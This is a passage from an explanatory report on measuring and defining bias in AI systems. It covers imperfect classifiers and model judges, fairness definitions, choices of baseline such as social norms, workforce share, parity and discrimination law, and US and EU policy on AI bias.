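so a true improvement of 10 points reads as 7.8 points in the first example. The classifier understates the improvement but can't invent one or reverse it. The doubt is justified if the method also changes the pictures in a way that affects the classifier, for instance by making women's faces blurrier or darker.

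The correction requires accurate error rates. Researchers usually measure these on real photographs, and generated faces may be easier or harder to classify. An auditor who assumed a TPR of 0.80 when it was really 0.65 would adjust 20.9% to 24.2%, still well below the true 30%. Separate rates for darker- and lighter-skinned people would help, but estimating them requires labeling enough generated pictures by hand. Dividing by TPR − FPR also widens the margin of error, by a factor of about 1.6 when TPR is 0.65. The method tested by Teo and colleagues allows only two categories, and the human labels behind it record how people look rather than how they identify.

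For attributes that vary by degree, the main problem is where the classifier sets the boundary. Zhang and colleagues used one classifier on both real and generated faces, which removes some of the error, but they still found the largest shifts in attributes such as "young" and "smiling", where many faces lie close to the boundary. If an attribute follows a bell curve, for example, shifting the whole curve by a tenth of a standard deviation moves 4% of faces across a boundary at the centre, but only 0.6% across a boundary two standard deviations away. A small change in how faces look can therefore noticeably change how many are classified as "young".

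Seshadri and colleagues counted only faces that CLIP labelled with at least 90% confidence. The 2024 edition of *The Bias Amplification Paradox* adds a comparison with human labels and reports accuracy above 95% across racial groups on a standard set of photographs. Even so, discarding unclear faces can change the result if CLIP is less confident about women than about men.

### Language models as judges

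Researchers increasingly use another language model to judge stories and chatbot answers. The arithmetic is the same as for pictures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the correction above, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

False alarms matter most when bias is rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of biased answers and wrongly flags 5% of unbiased ones. If 2% of a model's answers are biased, the judge flags 1.8% + 4.9% = 6.7% of all answers. If a new version halves the bias to 1%, the judge still flags 5.9%, which looks like a minor improvement. The correction recovers the true figures only if researchers know the judge's error rates precisely. In one example from Lee and colleagues, estimating a rate to within about 5 percentage points takes about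 200 human-labelled answers, and that margin is far too wide for a bias of 2%.

A judge whose error rates differ between two models can reverse the comparison between them. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a change to a system raises the true share of good answers from 63% to 65%. The judge recognises 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's, and it wrongly accepts 5% of the bad answers from both, so the measured share falls by 0.25 percentage points. The same problem can affect matched models, because a filter that removes dialect from the training data could change how a model writes, and so how well a judge recognises bias in its answers.

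Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in practice. He had language models judge whether two other models had answered exam questions correctly, and described each judge by

J = share of correct answers it accepts + share of wrong answers it rejects − 1

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when judging one model's answers and 0.09 when judging the other's. Using one correction for both models magnifies such a mismatch by 1 / J, and in biology the corrected estimates ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. On mathematics questions, the judges' error rates were more similar for the two models, and the estimates were more accurate. Fiedler recommends labelling some answers from each model by hand and reporting J for both.

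The usual evidence that a model judge is reliable is its agreement with people, which varies with the question. In *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), two judges read stories for gender bias. They matched the majority of four human annotators 82% to 86% of the time on which character had higher status, but only about 69% on who the main character was. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, a judge agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other. When the same judge reread 200 of the answers, 6% of its stereotype labels changed, mostly for long texts near the cutoff.

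Even high agreement can be misleading. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that a program using only surface features reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. A good judge has to ignore irrelevant changes, such as formatting, and respond to small changes that matter. For bias, researchers could test this by swapping the names in an answer and then reversing which person it favours.

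Judges can also have the biases they are supposed to detect. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 biases, including gender and race, and found that even strong judges were susceptible to several. Instructions can also influence judges. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), the prompt for the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, described candidate A as belonging to a privileged group and candidate B to a marginalised one. The judge only had to record which candidate each answer favoured, but the order of the candidates also affected the answers, so some of the recorded preferences may have been unrelated to group.

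People disagree about what is offensive or stereotyped, so a judge that agrees with the majority may not agree with the people an answer describes. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested whether telling a judge to answer as a member of a particular group helps. The average effect was small only because the instruction moved judges closer to some groups' views and further from others', especially those of minority groups.

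### Can a general-purpose model be fair?

Better measurement would not settle which standard a model should meet. Anthis and colleagues argue that the fairness definitions developed for classifiers can't fully carry over to general-purpose language models, even if measurement posed no practical difficulties.

The simplest of these definitions requires a system to ignore attributes such as gender. A lender can delete the gender column from a table of applicants, but this may not be enough. When some women received much lower credit limits on the Apple Card than their husbands, the bank replied that it did not consider gender. Ordinary text has no such column to delete. Language models can guess an author's age, sex and location from a few posts, and removing every clue would destroy the text's meaning. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a woman who found a trip to South America easy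 because she grew up in Portugal. Removing her origin would also remove the reason she found the trip easy.

Measuring group fairness means comparing rates between groups, as in the dispute over COMPAS. This requires a defined population, a defined decision and a way to know which decisions were right. A court's risk tool has the first two and a rough version of the third, but a chatbot has users all over the world who ask it for everything from poems to medical advice. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof that no useful model can be fair across all the populations it might serve. Removing information about sex for one use can also harm another, because a model should ignore sex when it assesses a loan but may need to consider it when it recommends a drug dose.

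The number of cases adds to the difficulty. With 20 uses, 10 populations and 8 attributes, there are 1,600 combinations to test. Testing the attributes in pairs, such as race with gender, adds another 5,600.

Other definitions of fairness have different problems. One requires a system to treat similar people similarly, but nobody has a measure of similarity that works for job applications, poems and symptoms alike. Another asks whether a decision would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Researchers often approximate this by changing a name or a dialect, but a person of another race would usually have had a different life as well. A third requires search engines to give the producers of content a fair share of visitors. If a chatbot answers a question from several websites without linking to them, their shares may be equal only because none of them gets any visitors.

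Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their case mathematically and that new definitions made for general-purpose models might avoid the problems. They also leave open how closely a model could satisfy the existing definitions in practice. For now, they recommend testing models in particular settings together with the people affected, and they want developers to publish data on how people use their products. AI could help extend such tests to more settings, though they warn that an AI evaluator may repeat its own blind spots.

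Their argument is persuasive against any claim that a model is fair for every purpose, but much weaker against a test of one use. An employer who uses a chatbot to screen applicants for a single job has a defined population and a defined decision, and will eventually learn how the people hired performed. The older definitions of fairness therefore apply, but so do the conflicts between them and the problem of missing outcomes for rejected applicants. Researchers can also still measure inheritance without first establishing what a perfectly fair model would do. They can compare two models on the same task and find that a filter or reward model made one of them worse for a group.

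## Prevailing social norms as a standard, and the alternatives

A matched comparison can show that a filter changed how a model treats a group, but calling the change a bias requires a baseline. The most obvious baseline is the prevailing norm, meaning what most people in a society, or most of those asked, currently accept as appropriate. Courts, governments and researchers also use other baselines, so the same output can be judged biased or unbiased depending on which one is used.

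### One generator, several baselines

Suppose an image generator shows women in 20% of its pictures of an occupation. Women appear in 30% of the training pictures of that occupation and hold 40% of the actual jobs.

| Baseline | Women | Generator's shortfall | What the shortfall measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 30% | 10 points | Amplification |
| Workforce | 40% | 20 points | How far the pictures misstate who does the job |
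| Parity | 50% | 30 points | Distance from equal representation |

The 30-point gap from parity has three sources of equal size. The workforce is 10 points short of parity, the training pictures are 10 points short of the workforce, and the generator's output is 10 points short of its training pictures. A developer can work on the last two but can't change who holds the jobs.

The direction of the bias can also depend on the baseline. If the developer raises the share to 45%, the generator shows too few women relative to parity but too many relative to the workforce. The workforce figure also needs a country and a date, since women may hold 40% of these jobs in one country and 15% in another.

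The choice of baseline does not change how much bias the generator inherits. If the generator would have shown 26% women without a biased filter, the filter accounts for 6 percentage points of the shortfall under all three baselines.

The usefulness of a public opinion survey depends on the question. Asking what share of these workers are women measures beliefs, which can be wrong and which pictures can influence, as Kay, Matuszek and Munson found with image search. Asking what the pictures should show comes closer to measuring a norm. If 55% of people prefer the workforce figure and 35% prefer parity, the developer has a reason to choose the workforce figure but learns nothing new about the occupation or the generator.

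### The case for prevailing norms

The best argument for prevailing norms is legitimacy. A few companies write the rules for systems that people use all over the world, and nobody elected their staff. Following public standards limits how far developers can impose their own.

Prevailing norms are also predictable, because people know roughly what their own society accepts. Courts rely on this when they ask what a reasonable person would have done. Developers can measure norms too, using datasets such as Social Chemistry 101. Released in 2020, it contains about 292,000 short rules of everyday conduct with judgments from crowd workers, which a developer can compare with a model's judgments.

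Prevailing norms largely settle some questions, such as whether a word is an insult. That depends mostly on how people use and hear the word, so a chatbot that ignored the norm would be wrong. Other questions, such as whether an employer may reject an applicant because of her name, do not depend on how many people approve. The objections below matter most for these questions.

### When the norm contains the bias

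If bias means distance from the prevailing norm, a model that reproduces a common prejudice is unbiased. In Gallup's polls, 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, compared with 94% in 2021. By this definition, a chatbot that advised such couples to separate would have counted as unbiased in 1958.

Some of the systems described earlier would also do well by this standard. For example, GPT-5's judgments of which face looks more competent nearly always matched human stereotypes. When most crowd workers mistake harmless African American Language (AAL) for abuse, a toxicity classifier whose labels match theirs makes no measurable error.

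A defender of prevailing norms can reply that people hold general principles as well as specific beliefs. Someone may accept a stereotype about older workers and also believe that employers should judge applicants on merit. Developers could apply the general principle and reject the stereotype. This is a good reply, but a survey can't determine which of two conflicting norms should take priority. Developers would need an argument about fairness to choose between them, which relying on prevailing norms was supposed to make unnecessary.

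### Whose norms prevail

Groups often disagree about what is acceptable. For *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) asked volunteers around the world to judge examples from existing datasets. In one task, 612 people rated the social acceptability of 300 situations from the Social Chemistry dataset. Men's average rating for "telling a woman what to do" was "it's okay", while women's was "it's bad".

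Santy and colleagues then correlated each group's average ratings with the answers of GPT-4 and of Delphi, a 2021 system for making moral judgments. Some of the results, by where people had lived longest, were:

| Region | Ratings | Correlation with Delphi | Correlation with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltic | 140 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| English-speaking | 8,289 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Confucian | 528 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
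| African-Islamic | 316 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Latin American | 281 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that the datasets and models align most with Western, white, college-educated and younger people, and least with groups such as non-binary people and non-native English speakers.

The comparison between regions is weaker than it looks, because the English-speaking averages rest on about 28 ratings per situation and the Latin American ones on about one. An average of many ratings contains less random noise, so it correlates better with everything. Statisticians estimate the reliability of an average of n ratings as

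reliability = nα / [1 + (n − 1)α]

where α measures how well individual raters agree. In the English-speaking group α was 0.51, which gives a reliability of 0.97 for 28 ratings and 0.51 for one. If the English-speaking group had supplied only one rating per situation, its correlation with Delphi would have been about 0.61 × √(0.51 / 0.97) = 0.44. That lies between the Latin American and African-Islamic figures, so the number of ratings could explain most of the gap. The Confucian result for GPT-4 also fits poorly with a simple Western bias, since it equals the English-speaking one with a sixteenth as many ratings.

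Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, looked for differences within one country. They used 400 rules from Social Chemistry. For each rule, 50 people from a pool of 100 Americans had already estimated what share of people would agree with it, choosing from five bands that ran from "under 1%" to "over 90%". Galarnyk and colleagues asked 11 language models the same question and measured how many bands each model's answer was from the most common answer in each demographic group.

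Nine of the models were closest to people aged 18 to 29, and the other two to people in their thirties. All 11 were closest to people who had never married and had no children, but this is also more common among young adults, so these may not be three separate findings. Results for income were less consistent, with eight models closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000 and three, including GPT-4o, closest to people earning under $30,000. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

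The annotators' answers also raise doubts about how well norms can be measured. The 100 annotators agreed with one another no more than chance would predict (α = −0.032), even though they all lived in the same country and were estimating what other people think. This figure may overstate their disagreement, because α can be close to zero even when most people choose the same band. Still, using the prevailing norm as a baseline requires knowing what it is, and these answers were not a reliable guide to it.

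### Norms that change after training

A model's parameters stay fixed until someone retrains it, while public opinion changes. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, warn of "value-lock", in which technology built on language models reinforces older and less inclusive ideas. Social movements often try to change how people talk, and the training data of an earlier model does not include the new language. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, give the example of a model that defines a family as a man and a woman who marry and have children. This definition leaves out many families, and the model can keep producing it after the norm has changed.

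A new model can also be out of date, because it learns from old text. Suppose acceptance of some practice rose steadily from 30% to 70% over 20 years, and a model learns from text spread evenly over that period. The average acceptance in its training data is 50%, which was the level ten years ago. The model would treat opinion as evenly split, even though most people now accept the practice. More recent text, or later training on current opinions, would bring the model closer to current opinion.

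In *Do language models practice what they preach?*, Watson, Lee and colleagues (2025) report results that fit this account. They asked models to complete sentences in "correct" or "natural" language, then compared the word choices with those the models made when told to sound conservative or progressive. For singular "they" referring to a named person, a fairly recent reform, the "correct" choices were closest to the conservative ones. For older reforms such as "congressperson", the results were mixed. But when the prompts described political values (for example, avoiding "overly PC language") instead of naming a side, the "correct" choices were nearly always closer to the conservative ones.

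The tests used nine models released by 2024, some very small, so current chatbots may behave differently. When a model labels singular "they" less natural, the label may also accurately reflect usage. This becomes a problem when someone uses the model to correct a document and its output presents the more common form as the right one. Watson and colleagues suggest that such advice could slow the adoption of new language, though they did not test its effect on readers.

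Value lock-in is probably a smaller problem for commercial chatbots than it seemed in 2021, since developers often replace their models and can update the instructions that guide them. Outdated test sets may now be the more persistent problem. Galarnyk and colleagues compared models from 2024 with opinions collected in 2019 and 2020, so a model that had kept up with changing norms could have scored worse.

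A model that is constantly updated to match prevailing norms will also follow them if opinion turns against a minority. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, ask how developers can avoid hard-coding today's mainstream norms in ways that limit ethical change. More frequent surveys can keep the standard current, but they can't show whether a change is an improvement.

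### Describing a norm and applying it

Even an accurate, current record of what people do or say may not match what they would endorse as a rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, showed a related gap in labels for training data. They asked two groups of people to label pictures or texts to which a rule applied, such as an apartment building's ban on aggressive dogs. One group only described what they saw, for example whether the dog looked aggressive. The other group knew the rule and judged whether the dog broke it.

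The researchers then counted a violation whenever the descriptions included a forbidden feature. This produced more violations than people found when they applied the rule themselves. The two kinds of label differed by an average of 8% for pictures of clothing under a dress code and 20% for the dogs. Models trained on the descriptions were also harsher than models trained on the judgments. People apparently make allowances when they know a label will count against someone.

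Many datasets that developers treat as records of norms contain neither kind of judgment in pure form. The annotators in the study by Galarnyk and colleagues estimated how many people would agree with a rule, but did not have to say whether they agreed themselves. A person can correctly predict that most people tolerate a practice and still think it should stop. Philosophers trace this distinction between "is" and "ought" to David Hume, and it became the main issue in the dispute over Delphi.

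### The dispute over Delphi

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, an online system that gave short verdicts, such as "it's rude" or "it's okay", on situations users typed in. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgments, many of them from Social Chemistry. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, they reported that human evaluators approved of up to 92.1% of its answers, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3 without special training.

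In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argued that the Delphi project confused describing moral opinions with making moral judgments. The training data recorded what some people thought about brief descriptions, but Delphi's answers took the form of verdicts. Combining people's judgments also hid their disagreements, and the resulting opinion belonged to no particular person who could be asked for reasons or held responsible.

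Jiang and colleagues said that Delphi was descriptive. They argued that AI systems need some grasp of ordinary morality to avoid obvious wrongs, and that people's judgments of many concrete cases are a sensible place to start. In a later version of their paper, they linked this approach to the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal that moral principles could be derived from the considered judgments of competent people.

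Rawls's proposal supports Delphi only in part. He wanted judgments that people had made carefully, with knowledge of the facts and no personal stake, and he used them to find principles that could then help correct some of those judgments. Crowd workers who label thousands of one-line situations rarely meet those conditions, and Delphi had no step for using principles to correct the majority's judgments.

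Like any score based on a prevailing norm, the 92.1% figure measures agreement with the raters, so a prejudice they shared with the training data would not have lowered it.

Different wording would answer part of the criticism. "Most of the American crowd workers we asked would call this rude" is a factual claim that someone can check, and a system that predicts opinions this way can be useful to researchers. The new wording would not help when software acts on the prediction, for instance by refusing a request or rejecting an applicant. The developer has then turned a description into a rule and should justify that rule to the people affected.

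### Google, Washington and "woke AI"

In February 2024, users of Google's chatbot Gemini found that it drew people of varied ethnicities even where this was historically inaccurate, such as in pictures of German soldiers in the Second World War. In response, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. The company said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. It restored the feature that August with a newer image model, at first only for paying users.

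The episode shows the problem when a developer applies one baseline to every prompt. A varied set of people is a reasonable response to a request for "a doctor", which has no single correct answer. But a request for a German soldier in 1943 has a historical baseline, and an image that departs from it misinforms the user.

In July 2025, President Trump issued an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Without naming Google, the order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. It blames these changes on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it defines to include "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" and the incorporation of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically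 neutral.

Under this definition, some corrections for bias count as bias. The order was written for language models, but if it were applied to the invented case, raising the share of women from 20% to parity could look like manipulation. Raising it to 40%, the share in the workforce, would be easier to defend as accurate. The order does not specify which baseline neutrality requires. It allows developers to build in ideological judgments if the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

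The guidance that followed, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), is drier in tone. It repeats the order's rule against favouring "ideological dogmas such as DEI" but omits "such as DEI". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) observed that the text reads more like the government's rules for high-risk contracts. Agencies must at least obtain a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model, materials for users and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. Agencies had until March 2026 to change their purchasing rules, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

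The policy is still in force and spreading. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates for applying the two principles on October 20, 2026. In its memo, the Pentagon called compliance with the White House directives mandatory but let each part of the department adapt the wording.

*川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected to the US government purchasing agency's draft contract terms. The group said the terms relied on vague standards, so companies couldn't tell what would satisfy them. It asked that companies be required to make commercially reasonable efforts to comply, rather than to comply strictly.

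The same article summarises a Washington Post analysis of chatbots' answers on about 29 sensitive issues. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time, gave both sides 47% of the time, and never gave only right-leaning arguments. That is a clear skew if neutrality means treating the two American parties alike. If it means following majority opinion or the available evidence, one would have to check each issue to tell whether the answers are skewed. An answer halfway between the American parties may also be far from the centre in another country.

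### What discrimination law requires

Discrimination law provides a more developed standard, although it is changing in the United States. It covers disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, and disparate impact. Constangy's *The Big Ten* explains that an employer can be liable for disparate impact if a neutral policy disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification.

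Suppose a screening tool selects 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants without using race. The ratio of the two rates is 0.70, which fails the four-fifths guideline and suggests disparate impact. The employer can still defend the tool by showing that it measures something the job requires. But if the employer lowers the passing score for Black applicants only, that is disparate treatment. Employers therefore have a legal incentive to look for a different test that predicts performance as well and has less disparate impact.

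The four-fifths guideline comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on job discrimination, plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines. According to the law firm Ogletree, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but the agency had not yet issued one. AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission* adds that the EEOC's enforcement plan prioritizes disparate treatment and moves away from disparate impact.

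If the guidelines were withdrawn, workers could still sue on their own over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. But withdrawal would remove the best-known numerical test and make federal enforcement less likely. A tool that an auditor called biased in 2023 could therefore face no federal objection in 2027, even if neither the tool nor its effects on people had changed.

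The European Union is adding duties, but later than planned. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview classes CV-sorting software as high-risk. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, the rules for such uses begin to apply on December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on August 2, 2028. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards are not ready. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

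The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July regulation that postponed these dates, calls detecting and correcting bias a substantial public interest. It covers biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that European law prohibits. It also lets more companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, for this purpose. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the conditions, which include showing that synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough and deleting the sensitive data afterwards.

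An American agency buying a chatbot asks whether its developer has pushed the output towards a social goal, while European rules will require the makers of hiring software to look for disadvantage and reduce it. A developer selling in both markets may have to describe the same correction to Americans as removing error and to Europeans as protecting rights.

### Rights, harm and participation

Legal rights have clear advantages over public opinion as a standard. Legislatures and courts are accountable for them, people can enforce them, and they protect minorities from majorities. But they work better as a minimum than as a complete standard. They differ between countries, and governments can narrow them, as the plans for the 1978 guidelines illustrate. They also apply mostly to decisions about jobs, loans, housing and public services. An image generator that draws only men as chief executives,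 or a chatbot that writes stereotyped stories, probably violates nobody's legal rights.

Another approach is to ask who ends up worse off. This identifies biases that would be excused under a prevailing norm, such as the one in the race-adjusted kidney formula, which was accepted medical practice. The size of the effect also counts, so a skew in pictures that millions of children see would matter more than the same skew in a rarely used tool.

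Harm is much harder to measure when no single decision causes it. One stereotyped picture has almost no effect, and the effect of a million depends on what else people see. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Some would say that a chatbot harms speakers of African American Language by answering them only in White Mainstream English, but some of those speakers prefer it.

It therefore makes sense to ask the people affected, who often notice things that developers and their software miss, as native speakers did when they checked the texts labelled AAL. Their participation can also give a decision some of the legitimacy that developers lack. But it takes time and money, and members of a group disagree with each other. Whoever recruits the participants influences the answer, and a small panel may have to speak for millions of people.

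One reason not to save money by having a language model stand in for a community is that it may describe the community's norms more generically than its members would. In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) gave people from China, India, Iran and the United States the plots of 20 films from their own country and asked which social norms the stories involved. They gave GPT-4o the same task. Other people from each country rated GPT-4o's norms about as accurate as the human ones and less stereotyped, but more generic.

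Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o predict whether people from a given country would agree with various norms, and its predictions were again stereotyped. A developer who used the model to simulate Iranians might therefore mistake a stereotype for their actual views. Many of the human participants lived in English-speaking countries, so their views may also differ from those of people who never left their home countries.

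### When to treat groups differently

Many tests of bias assume that a fair model gives the same answer whichever group a question mentions. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that this assumption is sometimes wrong. For example, compulsory military registration in the United States applies to men but not women, so a model should answer differently for each. Calling Muslims terrorists is also likely to do more harm than calling girls terrorists, because it repeats an existing stereotype.

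Wang and colleagues' benchmark has about 16,000 questions in eight scenarios, some of which call for treating groups differently and some for treating them the same. It needs both kinds because a model that ignored groups completely would do well on the equal-treatment questions and fail the others. They tested ten models and found that performance on the benchmark was distinct from performance on ordinary fairness tests. Some existing methods for reducing bias backfired, which is understandable if they teach a model to ignore groups.

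Wang and colleagues separate questions of fact from questions of value. Anyone can look up who must register for the draft, but deciding which insult is worse takes a judgment about harm, so the benchmark has to adopt its own standard. Facts can also be uncertain or out of date. The kidney formula, for example, was an attempt to treat groups differently for a scientific reason, and a benchmark written in 2010 might have marked it as correct. Developers who use tests like this one should record the evidence behind each expected difference and review it as they would any other medical or legal claim.

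### Using several standards

Johnson and colleagues argue for comparing models against several value systems instead of choosing one. Their position, moral value pluralism, holds that different values can be legitimate and still conflict. On this view, some values may still be better than others because they suit a situation better or exclude fewer people.

In 2021 Johnson and colleagues asked an early version of GPT-3 to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from different countries. The model recast Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, and Angela Merkel's humanitarian appeal as a call for immigration control. Its summaries of United Nations documents stayed closer to the original values, perhaps because many countries had negotiated the wording. Where they could, the researchers compared the changes with World Values Survey data from many countries to see whose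 opinions the changes resembled. They examined only a few texts they had chosen and a model that no longer exists, so the study is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about current chatbots.

Reporting against several baselines takes little extra work. For the invented occupation, a developer could publish the 20% figure next to the training data share, the workforce share and parity, and let readers judge. Developers should name the baselines before they test, or they can advertise whichever gives the best result.

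An image generator still has to draw somebody, so the developer has to choose a standard. That standard can vary with the task. Images of historical subjects should follow the historical record, and hiring tools have to comply with the law and predict job performance. For forms of address, the prevailing norm is a reasonable default if the chatbot changes it when a user asks. The right standard for prompts such as "a doctor" remains unsettled, because accuracy and equal representation are both defensible aims.

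For those prompts, a developer could state the proportion it aims for and let users change it, as Fair Diffusion does. That would fit the American order's exception for judgments that users can easily discover, and it would meet the pluralists' demand to know whose values a system follows. But most people never change a default, so the developer's choice would still determine most of the pictures.
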